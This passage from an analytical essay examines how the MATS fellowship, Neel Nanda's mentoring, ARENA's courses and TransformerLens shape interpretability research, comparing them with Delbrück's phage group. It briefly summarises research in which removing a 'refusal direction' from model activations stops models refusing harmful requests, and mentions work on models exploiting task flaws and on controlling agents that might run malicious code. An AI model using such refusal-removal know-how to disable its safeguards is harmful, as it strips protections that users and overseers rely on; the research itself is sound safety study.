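| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | Whole program, Kidd's rough figure | 26% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams in the empirical track, without Nanda's | 24% |

The first rise seems to have been an accident. In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations (tests of what models can or will do) or demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The following winter, two thirds of the mentors were new to the program, and the share of talks on mechanistic interpretability reached 37%. Rocket and colleagues concluded that the agenda had been overrepresented. They planned to cut its share in the next program in favor of evaluations, control and scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them). MATS's choices had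 thus produced a mix it did not want in the same cohort for which it wrote down its worry about unintentional steering.

A year later, the share of fellows working on interpretability had roughly halved, from 44% to 23%. This is the best comparison in the table because both figures count fellows. MATS reports that more people applied to mentor interpretability that winter than any other subject. It accepted seven of those 24 applicants (29%), compared with half of those in the other four areas. Interpretability mentors got slightly more places each than other mentors, so interpretability's share of fellows is higher than its share of mentors. In its summary of the cohort, MATS describes the change as a deliberate rebalancing.

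MATS cut back interpretability even though many established researchers wanted to supervise it and many newcomers wanted to learn it. This is good evidence that the program does more than respond to demand from mentors and applicants. But it may have been following demand from elsewhere. Governments had begun to set up AI safety institutes that needed people to test models, and work on control was gaining support at the large companies. MATS could have been steering newcomers toward these two subjects as they became popular.

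Since then, the share seems to have stayed near a quarter. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the current program was about 26% interpretability and 27% evaluations. The host had asked about mentors, but Kidd did not specify whether the percentages referred to mentors or fellows. At the end of that program, MATS (2026) classified 17 of the fellows' 54 posters as interpretability and only six as evaluations.

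Evaluations probably fell from 27% of the program to 11% in a few months because different people classified projects differently, or because projects changed subject along the way. Several of the interpretability posters were about whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can be trusted, which can be studied without looking at activations. Interpretability's share may therefore look stable partly because the word was used more broadly.

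The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process classifies eight of the 34 empirical-track streams for summer 2026 as interpretability, one of which also counts as control. Adding Nanda's stream would bring the share to about 26%. That figure leaves out the theory and policy tracks, so interpretability's share of all streams was probably lower.

The official categories are no longer much help in measuring interpretability's share of the program. MATS used to have an interpretability track, but it now groups streams mostly by the kind of work they involve, so interpretability is in the empirical track with evaluations and control. For autumn 2026, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. Both widen the range of topics on offer, but without a count of fellows by subject, we can't tell whether interpretability's share has fallen.

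### Cutting a topic is easier than growing one

After the winter 2023–24 figures came out, a reader who works in AI policy argued that the fellows' interests were largely a product of the program, since MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows. The reader wanted far more governance mentors. Kidd replied that MATS had been trying to recruit them. It had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It then wrote to 25 people ahead of the next rounds, and seven expressed interest, which led to four governance mentors for summer 2024. Other fellowships had already recruited many of the suitable people.

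Two years later, governance had not grown much. It accounted for 10% of fellows in winter 2024–25, and Kidd gave the same figure in January 2026. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the researchers who rate potential mentors had tended to rate those in governance relatively low, although many of the raters work on governance themselves.

MATS can therefore cut back a subject with many willing mentors much more easily than it can expand one with few. Within interpretability too, if only two or three senior researchers work on a question, a program that depends on mentors can train only a handful of newcomers to work on it, however important its staff think the question is.

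### Who rates the mentors

MATS introduced a formal panel of advisers for winter 2024–25 and describes the result as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisers, advisers help choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the specific projects. In that round, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have room for 80.

MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. Each adviser rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas the adviser knew well, and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset any bias among the advisers.

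Half of the advisers worked on some kind of interpretability, so a lack of specialists on the panel did not cause the subject's low acceptance rate. The specialists may have judged weaker applicants in their own field harshly, or MATS may have given the places it reserved for variety to applicants in other subjects. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

A commenter objected that outsiders could not check the chain from such summary figures. MATS then named ten of the advisers, with their permission. They included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, both longtime interpretability mentors, and several others who had mentored at MATS. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Even so, established mentors helped decide which newer researchers could recruit through the program.

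One reason to consult them is that few other people can judge the work. A panel like this will probably do well at recognizing good research within existing agendas. It may do worse with an unfamiliar agenda, which has no specialists to argue for it and will need one of the places MATS keeps for variety. Kidd said in 2026 that the panel had grown to between 20 and 40 people, which should reduce the influence of any one of them.

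### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda has trained more people at MATS than most mentors could. In winter 2023–24, he chose ten of his 30 trainees as fellows, and they made up nearly a sixth of the 63 fellows in a cohort with more than 20 mentors. If 44% of the fellows, or about 28, worked on interpretability, he supervised roughly a third of them. Without his stream, interpretability's share of fellows would have been about 34%, so a single decision about one mentor's places moved it by ten percentage points.

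His influence also reaches people who do not get a place. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that five people from the online phase of an earlier round found other MATS mentors through it, and that he helped eight to ten others turn their short projects into papers. Another 14 people followed the winter 2023–24 training as auditors, with no chance of a place. By summer 2026, according to MATS, he had worked with about 60 fellows. He planned to take about eight people that summer, from a cohort of 120.

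That winter's cohort produced one of the stream's best-known papers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models. For each model, they found a direction by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

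Other fellows worked on sparse autoencoders. The trainees of winter 2023–24 heard lectures on them and read *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published weeks earlier. MATS lists two papers co-authored by Nanda among the summer 2024 cohort's research, on how to build better autoencoders and how to measure their quality. This sequence suggests that here the stream spread an interest that a large laboratory had already made prominent. By winter 2025, fellows' papers with Nanda included a test of whether the autoencoders were useful and a study of misleading chains of thought. His fellows' topics changed as his own view of the methods changed, but much of the field was also turning to newly released reasoning models.

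Some alumni have gone on to teach the subject. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in winter 2023–24, leads a model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. He has also mentored at LASR Labs, where he and his trainees published a paper on a flaw in sparse autoencoders. The topic passed from Nanda to Bloom, and then to Bloom's trainees in a different program.

In other cases, it is hard to credit the mentor. MATS's *Can Rager* profiles a physics graduate who began a set of tests for interpretability methods with Nanda and others in summer 2024. He was already an interpretability researcher by then, because ARENA and another program had led him to work on finding circuits in language models.

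Some fellows later moved to other topics. In MATS's list for winter 2025, Andy Arditi, first author on the refusal paper, is on a paper about training models to admit when they are exploiting a flaw in their task. Cody Rushing, who had written with Nanda about how language models compensate for damaged components, is on a paper about controlling AI agents that might try to run malicious code. Neither paper is mainly about how models work internally. These are only two of Nanda's 60 or so fellows, and nobody has published a full list of what the group now studies.

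### What mentors gain

Many mentors hoped that MATS would advance their particular agenda, but in the survey after winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues found that far fewer said it had. This was the largest gap between what mentors had hoped for and what they got. Slightly more mentors reported helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience than had expected to. If mentors were steering the field toward their own questions, one would expect more of them to say that the program had advanced those questions.

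MATS attributes the gap to first-time mentors who expected too much from ten weeks, which is plausible because most of the mentors were new. Mentoring also took time away from projects that mentors pursued outside MATS, according to about three quarters of those who responded, and 95% said that one more fellow would have slowed their own work. A mentor who supervises beginners for several hours a week may make less short-term progress on an agenda than they would alone.

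The survey cannot rule out a slower effect, in which a fellow who contributes little in ten weeks works on the mentor's question for the next five years. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reported that someone from the previous cohort now had a job working on her research agenda.

One anonymous mentor went further and credited MATS with the whole line of work on *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. This work came from an earlier cohort's project on a maze-solving network. If the mentor is right, the program helped start a line of interpretability research and did not just add people to an existing one. But the mentor was judging their own project, and other groups were experimenting with similar edits to activations around the same time.

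### When a leading scientist dies

Biology offers a cleaner test of how much a field depends on its leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 scientists, from a pool of nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. These deaths make a good natural experiment because their timing usually has little to do with how promising a line of research is.

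The three economists first defined each scientist's field. They took papers in which the scientist had played a leading part and used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers on closely matching subjects. The matching relies on titles, abstracts and keywords, so it finds related work even if its authors never cited the scientist. Each resulting cluster of papers is a small subfield. The economists then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

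After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield. Everyone else published about 8% more, which made up for the co-authors' decline within about five years. Most of the new work came from people new to the subfield rather than from the scientist's established rivals. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

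So while they were alive, the leaders seem to have kept some able outsiders away. They rarely did so through formal power, since few of them were editing major journals or sitting on grant committees when they died. Outsiders may have thought it unwise to challenge a dominant figure in that person's own subfield. After a leader's death, fewer newcomers entered subfields where the leader's co-authors held influential positions in publishing or funding, or where researchers formed a close-knit group.

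This last result is the most relevant to MATS, where experienced mentors rate people who want to become mentors. An approach can outlast its founder if the founder's colleagues decide who gets resources next. The fall in co-authors' output also suggests that people who share a leader's topic may keep working on it partly because the leader supplies ideas, money or contacts.

The comparison fails in several ways. The scientists in the study died at around 61 on average and had often led their subfields for decades, while most interpretability mentors have been in their field for only a few years. A biologist entering a subfield usually needs a laboratory and a large grant, but a newcomer to interpretability can start with a laptop and a small public model. The mentors also bring newcomers in, with money from a program that tries to vary its topics. Former co-authors include senior colleagues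 as well as trainees, so their decline does not measure what happens to students who lose a teacher. Finally, death removes a leader completely, whereas a mentor who skips a round of MATS can still publish, advise and hire.

According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 round. Someone with access to the records could run a closer test by following the people who had hoped to join those streams to see whether they stayed with the streams' topics. The test would work only if the mentors had withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their research, and with three streams it could detect only a large effect.

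### Do trainees keep their mentors' topics?

The programs provide little evidence on this question. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024 and noted that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue in research, but it did not report whether they had studied it at MATS. One respondent said the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is roughly how inheriting an agenda would feel. But 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, so fellows could also have picked up their topics from one another.

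Nanda commented in 2024 that, in his experience, fellows often but not always want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. Kidd made a similar observation, but thought the demanding selection for those agendas might be enough to explain it.

Academic science has better records of who trained whom. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, used databases of these records to trace nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared the protégés' topics with those of their mentors across more than a million papers. To limit the effect of selection, they matched mentors with similar track records and reputations, some of whom won a major prize after training the protégé.

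The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to win prizes or reach similar distinction. They were also more likely to pioneer topics of their own, so close contact with an outstanding mentor need not keep a student on the mentor's topics. Across the sample, the most successful protégés were those who moved away from their mentors' topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with them. The study does not show that leaving a mentor's topic causes success, since the ablest people may find it easier to leave.

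This suggests that mentors may influence the interpretability agenda most in the first few years after a fellowship, when alumni are finishing projects and looking for jobs. Most MATS alumni are still at that stage. Mentors' influence on alumni's choice of topic could also fade faster than in academic science, because a three-month fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate.

Mentors may have a more lasting effect on things that trainees did not choose them for. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied young biomedical scientists who picked their postdoctoral advisers largely for their scientific interests. The advisers differed in how willing they were to patent their discoveries, which the young scientists had mostly not considered. Those who trained under advisers with patents were more likely to take out patents themselves,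 even after the researchers allowed for how the pairs had formed.

MATS fellows similarly pick a stream for its topic, but few pick one for the baselines its mentor insists on, the size of the models the mentor uses, or how soon the mentor gives up on a failing method. If fellows from different interpretability streams still differ in these habits years later, their mentors are a more likely cause than selection.

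## Courses: from the phage summer school to online tutorials

A mentor can supervise only a few people at a time, while a course can teach dozens and free online exercises can reach anyone with a computer. The ideas taught in courses may therefore spread more widely than any one mentor's interests, though they may leave a weaker impression.

In 1945, a physicist began teaching a summer course on *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria, and the group around it helped to found molecular biology. The course is a useful precedent because records survive of who attended and what they practiced, and enough time has passed to see what the group discovered and missed.

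### Why a physicist chose viruses

Max Delbrück trained in Germany as a theoretical physicist and spent part of 1931 with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces his move into biology to an idea of Bohr's. Light behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a stream of particles in others, and physicists need both descriptions even though they exclude each other. Bohr suspected that an organism might likewise be observable as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but not as both at once. Delbrück decided to learn enough biology to find out. In 1949, he still thought that some feature of living cells, perhaps even their ability to copy themselves, might require concepts beyond existing physics.

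He wanted to look for such a paradox in the simplest thing that reproduces. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study the genetics of fruit flies, but found the subject's jargon too difficult to master in a reasonable time. Then a colleague, Emory Ellis, showed him some experiments with phages. A phage is a virus made of protein and nucleic acid. It infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. On a plate covered with bacteria, each phage leaves a clear spot, or *plaque*, visible to the naked eye, so one can count individual viruses without seeing them. Delbrück later said this was like finding "atoms in biology".

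The experiments he and Ellis developed relied on this kind of counting. In one, they infected bacteria and diluted them heavily, so that newly released phages would rarely meet another bacterium. They plated samples every few minutes. An infected bacterium that has not yet burst makes one plaque, because all its phages come out in the same spot. Suppose a sample taken after ten minutes gives 100 plaques and one taken after forty gives 10,000. The bacteria have burst, and each has released about 100 phages. The counts give the length of the growth cycle and the yield per cell without any chemistry.

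Before Delbrück began working on phages, the geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested in 1922 that they might be the simplest model for studying genes, and Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian biologist, had done much of the groundwork. But Burnet changed fields and left no successors in phage research, and Ellis went back to studying tumors in mice after a year. Delbrück's main contribution was to recruit other people and get them to work in the same way.

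### Seven standard phages

The first two recruits were Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had trained in medicine, and Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Luria and Delbrück began working together in 1941, and Hershey joined them in 1943. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

At first, most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so two laboratories could get different results because their viruses were different. In 1944, Delbrück negotiated what Hayes calls a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of bacteria, *E. coli* B.

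The agreement soon made it easier to build on other people's work. In the summer of 1945, Joseph Reynolds produced bacteria resistant to all seven phages by selecting for resistance in five successive steps. Two colleagues had already cataloged the resistance mutations of strain B, so Reynolds could compare each of his steps with their list. He found that the mutations had accumulated independently, with one possible exception.

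Standards also left out some viruses. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945), the annual report of a research station on Long Island, New York, includes a note by a researcher who spent that summer trying to tame a "difficult" virus. Laboratories usually found new phages by passing filtered sewage or feces through a series of liquid cultures until one turned clear, which selects viruses that reliably destroy bacteria in liquid. This researcher instead picked a virus from a plaque on a plate. It made plaques only with the right amounts of broth and salt, at first did not clear a liquid culture, and did not seem closely related to any of the seven standard phages. According to the note, laboratories were likely to discard such viruses early.

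### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück taught the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor from July 23 to August 11, 1945. The laboratory hoped to increase the very small number of people who knew the techniques. Students spent nine half-days on experiments and nine on analyzing and discussing the results. To be admitted, they took a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. The prospectus listed no biology prerequisite.

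On the first day, students grew a stock of phage, counted it by plating, picked out resistant bacteria and isolated a new phage from feces. Later sessions covered classifying phages with antibodies, testing which bacteria resist which phages, running growth experiments like those of Delbrück and Ellis, and infecting bacteria with several phages at once. None of the planned sessions involved analyzing what a phage is made of. Several students stayed for the rest of the summer to do small research projects, so the course also gave them a start in research.

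Twelve people took the phage course in 1946, twice as many as the year before. They worked in pairs to save materials. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1946) reported that this helped greatly, because several were highly qualified bacteriologists and the partners taught each other. The standard was much higher than in 1945, and Delbrück added more advanced experiments.

The course ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 students, though Delbrück was the main instructor only for the first three years. According to the website Blue Skies Bench Space, the organizers wanted participants to leave as full members of the phage group or at least as "phage-literate converts", so the course was meant to spread a research agenda as well as teach technique.

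### The fluctuation test

The group's best-known early experiment, on how bacteria become resistant to phages, shows the agenda in practice. When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid turns clear as the cells burst. Some hours later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. Some bacteriologists thought the phage caused the resistance, while others thought a few bacteria had mutated before the phage arrived. It was hard to tell who was right, because the only way to detect a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage.

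Luria and Delbrück solved the problem with statistics in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). They grew many separate cultures, each started from at most a few hundred bacteria, exposed them all to the same phage and counted the resistant colonies. The two explanations predict very different amounts of variation between cultures.

Suppose resistance arises on exposure. Each of *n* bacteria then independently has the same small chance *p* of surviving. The mean number of survivors is *np*, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *np*(1 − *p*), which is almost the same as the mean because *p* is tiny. For example, five cultures might contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 resistant bacteria, which gives a mean of 2 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2.

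If resistance instead comes from earlier mutations, bacteria pass it on to their descendants. A mutation just before exposure leaves one resistant bacterium, but a mutation three divisions earlier leaves eight. Five cultures might then contain 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 resistant bacteria. The mean is still 2, but the variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 36)/5 = 9.2.

A simplified version of Delbrück's calculation shows why this happens in general. Let *m* be the expected number of mutations in the last generation before exposure. The generation before that had half as many bacteria, so its expected number of mutations is *m*/2, but each mutant leaves twice as many descendants.

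| Generations before the last | Expected mutations | Resistant descendants of each | Added to mean | Added to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *m* | 1 | *m* | *m* |
| 1 | *m*/2 | 2 | *m* | 2*m* |
| 2 | *m*/4 | 4 | *m* | 4*m* |
| 3 | *m*/8 | 8 | *m* | 8*m* |
| Total | | | 4*m* | 15*m* |

Every generation adds the same amount, *m*, to the mean. The variance grows much faster, because mutations that occur one generation earlier produce half as many families of mutants, but each family is twice as large and contributes four times as much to the variance. Over ten generations the mean is 10*m* and the variance is 1,023*m*. Most of this variance comes from early mutations, which are rare, so most cultures have few resistant bacteria and a few have many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays back less than the player puts in but sometimes pays a jackpot.

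The results clearly favored mutation. As a check on the method, Luria took ten samples from a single culture and found a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies with a variance of 15. He then took one sample from each of nine separate cultures and found a mean of 26.8 with a variance of 1,217. One sample had 125 resistant colonies, while the others had between 3 and 27.

The same approach gave an estimate of the mutation rate. In a larger experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. If cultures average *k* mutations each, the expected share with none is *e*^(−*k*), and setting this equal to 1/3 gives *k* ≈ 1.1. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, so the mutation rate was roughly three per billion bacteria in each round of division. But in all but one of the experiments, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted, and a second way of estimating the mutation rate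 gave a figure about five times as high.

Greenspan and Kukan (2024) note in *Historical Highlight* that Luria and Delbrück's result might have been harder to interpret if they had chosen a strain of bacteria other than the standard one. Some bacteria can acquire heritable resistance from an encounter with a phage by storing a piece of its DNA in what biologists now call the CRISPR system.

The experiment reduced a biological dispute to whether certain events are independent, which can be settled by counting. It left open which molecules change when a bacterium becomes resistant. Luria and Delbrück were at first frustrated that their counts varied so much from day to day, then realized that the variation was the evidence they needed. One would expect this kind of question and answer from a physicist, but the dispute came from bacteriology, and Hayes credits Luria with the idea of comparing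 separate cultures. Luria wrote to Delbrück about it, and two weeks later Delbrück replied with the mathematical theory. Physics therefore seems to have influenced how the group answered the question more than which question it asked.

### Who joined the group

Many members of the phage group were not physicists, although the group is famous for bringing physicists into biology. Hayes, citing Mullins's *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits came from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences.

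The first class lists show even fewer physicists. Five of the six students in 1945 were chemists, biochemists or bacteriologists, and the sixth was Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson, an Icelandic physicist. Five of the twelve students in 1946 had posts in biochemistry, and none had a post in physics. Well-known physicists came later, including Leo Szilard in 1947. Some of them had read *What Is Life?*, in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger presented Delbrück's early model of the gene and predicted that studying heredity would reveal new laws of physics. The book also attracted James Watson, who had studied biology and later worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick.

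Only eight people attended the group's first annual meeting in 1947, though later meetings drew hundreds. Of about 130 people who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high proportion for a three-week course, but everyone who attended had chosen to spend part of their summer on phages, and nobody knows how many of the 30 would have studied them anyway. Hayes says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest.

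In the early 1950s, Delbrück left phages for *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows toward light, hoping it would do for the study of the senses what phages had done for genetics. He organized eight workshops of about two months each, which attracted more than 100 people, mostly physicists, but no one else from the phage group switched to the fungus with him. This suggests the others had reasons to stay with phages other than following him, such as their skills, their colleagues and a supply of good problems.

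The workshops were also much less productive, although they had the same charismatic leader and a similar format. The fungus takes months to complete its sexual cycle, which made genetic experiments slow. One colleague thought the group might have progressed faster if it had worked on the organism's genetics and biochemistry early on, when it was producing many models with little experimental support. A course can teach people an approach, but their progress with it depends heavily on whether it suits the system they study.

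### What the phage group was slow to take up

The best-known omission is DNA. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York published good evidence that DNA is the substance that passes a hereditary trait from one type of pneumonia bacterium to another. Delbrück and Luria knew about this work before it was published. They had visited Avery, and Delbrück had seen a letter in which Avery cautiously suggested that genes might be made of DNA. Yet the group did little with the finding until 1952, when Hershey and Martha Chase published an experiment in which they labeled phage DNA with radioactive phosphorus and phage protein with radioactive sulfur. They found that the DNA entered the bacteria while most of the protein stayed outside.

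Hayes considers this experiment less rigorous than Avery's, so the group appears to have accepted weaker evidence because it came from a member and involved a familiar system. There were also good scientific reasons to hesitate over Avery's result in 1944. It concerned one trait in one species, most scientists thought DNA was too repetitive to carry complex information, and for several years no one could rule out that traces of protein were responsible. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, uses the case to ask how a published finding becomes something scientists rely on.

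Luria later gave a less flattering explanation. He said that he and Delbrück did not think in biochemical terms and were "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably in part unconsciously. He added that they had cared about how genes behave and not much about whether genes were made of protein or nucleic acid. Delbrück had never studied chemistry as a student.

Although the field was full of physicists, the class lists show that the course also attracted plenty of biochemists, including Rollin Hotchkiss and Harriet Taylor of the Rockefeller Institute, who worked on the same problem as Avery. The group had the necessary skills and contacts within reach, so its neglect of biochemistry probably had more to do with its leaders' tastes than with its recruits' backgrounds. Hershey, a microbiologist, eventually did the decisive experiment.

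The group was also late to study *lysogeny*, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to the cell's descendants without killing them, and here the standard system offers a simpler explanation. All seven of the treaty's phages kill the bacteria they infect. Another common laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, carries a dormant phage, but the treaty specified strain B. The usual way of finding new phages would also favor those that kill. André Lwoff in Paris, who did the most to revive the subject, met the group in 1946 and began working on lysogeny in about 1949. Even if nobody argued against studying lysogeny, students who learned only the standard experiments would not have come across it.

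Accounts of molecular biology disagree about how much credit the physicists deserve. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who said in 1968 that the field was based largely on concepts from physics, chemistry and mathematics, and notes that they did not mention biology. Wyatt wrote in 1972 that most people dated the field's beginning to Avery's paper, which came from medical bacteriology and biochemistry. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, thought the group had failed to find the new laws of physics it was looking for, and that its main achievement was to bring higher standards of experimental design and data analysis to microbial genetics. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, also emphasizes methods, arguing that the courses and their published manuals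 spread techniques that let scientists answer questions they previously could not. Stent's view fits the evidence best, because the physicists never found the paradox they were looking for, but their way of designing experiments remained in use.

### What ARENA's students rebuild

ARENA's interpretability week is the closest equivalent of the phage course. ARENA grew out of a bootcamp that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, ran in 2022 to teach machine learning to people interested in alignment. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, drew on Redwood's exercises for the first version of the curriculum. Participants still work in pairs and write the important parts of a system themselves.

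The course in summer 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. After that came a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations, and a final week for a project of the participant's choice. According to ARENA, the interpretability week aims to have people replicate the results of key papers. Its topics were:

- **Transformers:** participants build a model like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and generate text with it.
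- **Induction heads:** these components help a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after ABABA.
- **Indirect object identification:** this is the circuit that lets GPT-2 finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Superposition:** a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activity.
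- **Linear probes and sparse autoencoders:** both are ways of reading information from a model's activations.
- **Inference-time intervention:** participants change a model's activations while it runs in order to change its answers.
- **Activation oracles:** these are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Attribution graphs:** these diagrams trace which features contributed to a particular output.

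ARENA had recently completed its largest expansion. It wrote new interpretability material on probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs, although probes had already been on the January syllabus. It also added a chapter on alignment science, with exercises on how narrow training can lead to broader bad behavior, how to interpret models that reason in writing, and how to build agents that investigate other models. Several of these exercises do not require looking at a model's activations, so the course is moving beyond the study of circuits.

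The evidence suggests that ARENA mostly follows research at the large laboratories. Anthropic published work on attribution graphs in March 2025, more than a year before they appeared in the summer 2026 course. McDougall now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and all three guest speakers in the January interpretability week came from that company's interpretability team. In its report on the January course, ARENA said it wanted to hire someone to make sure the curriculum kept teaching "the most in-demand skills", which means it is trying to respond to demand rather than redirect it.

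A course that follows a field can still influence it, because participants spend their limited time on what is on the syllabus. Some of that material is several years old, such as induction heads, which date from 2022. In summer 2026, some participants said that they and others got through only about half of the intended interpretability material. One asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing.

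Delbrück's students practiced on a system that was still poorly understood, and on the first day they isolated a phage that nobody had studied. ARENA's participants, by contrast, mainly reproduce published results, at least until the final week. This is an efficient way to learn a method, and participants can tell when they have got it right, but it gives them little practice in deciding whether a question is worth asking. The admissions tests also differ, since Delbrück tested applicants on mathematics and ARENA tests them on programming.

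### TransformerLens and the introductory guides

Many of ARENA's interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, a free Python package that Neel Nanda created in 2022. It loads dozens of public language models in a common format, so newcomers can start an experiment without first learning how each model's code is organized. With a few lines of code, they can save all of a model's activations or replace some of them partway through a run.

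A common experiment is *activation patching*, which tests whether a component matters for a task. For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Suppose the score is 3, and it falls to −1 when the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher then runs the changed sentence again, but replaces one component's output with its output on the original sentence. If the score rises to 2.2, the component has restored (2.2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 80% of the difference, so it probably carries much of the information about who gave the drink. A researcher can repeat this automatically for every component in a small model.

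TransformerLens makes it much easier to find the components behind a short, well-defined behavior in a public model than to learn why training produced those components, or how a model behaves over a task that takes hours. Small models such as GPT-2 have become a common choice for exercises and first projects, much as *E. coli* B did for phage research. But the phage researchers explicitly agreed to share a system, while interpretability researchers have converged on theirs largely because it is convenient. The popularity of TransformerLens alone is not proof that it changed what people study, since it would also be popular if it simply met an existing need.

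Nanda also wrote some of the field's most widely used introductions, including a glossary and annotated reading lists. Around the end of 2022, he published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, sorted by subject and rated by difficulty. The subjects included circuits in small language models, models trained on simple algorithms, superposition, and changes during training. Such a list helps beginners who do not know which problems are both unsolved and manageable. It also gives one person's view of the field unusual reach, because beginners are the least able to judge what is missing.

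Newcomers also get their sense of when the subject began from the reading lists. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that popular guides and tutorials often start their survey of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, although NLP researchers had been publishing similar analyses since 2016. They give three examples, two involving Nanda, rather than a systematic count. Still, a self-taught newcomer has no supervisor to point out the earlier work.

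These guides pass on tastes as well as facts. In one from 2022, Nanda said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of the field in its culture and research taste, but did not strictly define it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the method. A newcomer could easily learn from this which group's work to read without learning a technical reason to prefer it.

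However, the subject has also attracted people who never took a course in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. The guides may have helped create this enthusiasm, but publicity from the large laboratories could have created it without them.

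### What ARENA's surveys measure

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the course. It also asks which part they liked best. These are the results for the three main subjects in 2026:

| Subject | January: rating | January: favorite of | Summer: rating | Summer: favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 15 of 29 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 9 of 26 |
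| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 5 of 29 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 8 of 26 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 4 of 29 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1 of 26 |

Participants felt that they had learned a lot. In summer, their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9, and in building a one-layer transformer from 6.6 to 9.2. Self-ratings measure skill imperfectly, but gains this large are plausible over a few weeks of full-time study.

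ARENA's results on confidence and enjoyment are weak evidence about which topics participants go on to choose. In summer, confidence rose most in evaluations, yet only one person liked that week best. Most participants would go into evaluations if growing confidence determined their choice, whereas more would go into interpretability if enjoyment did. Jobs, mentors and views about what matters most could easily outweigh both. There is also no comparison group.

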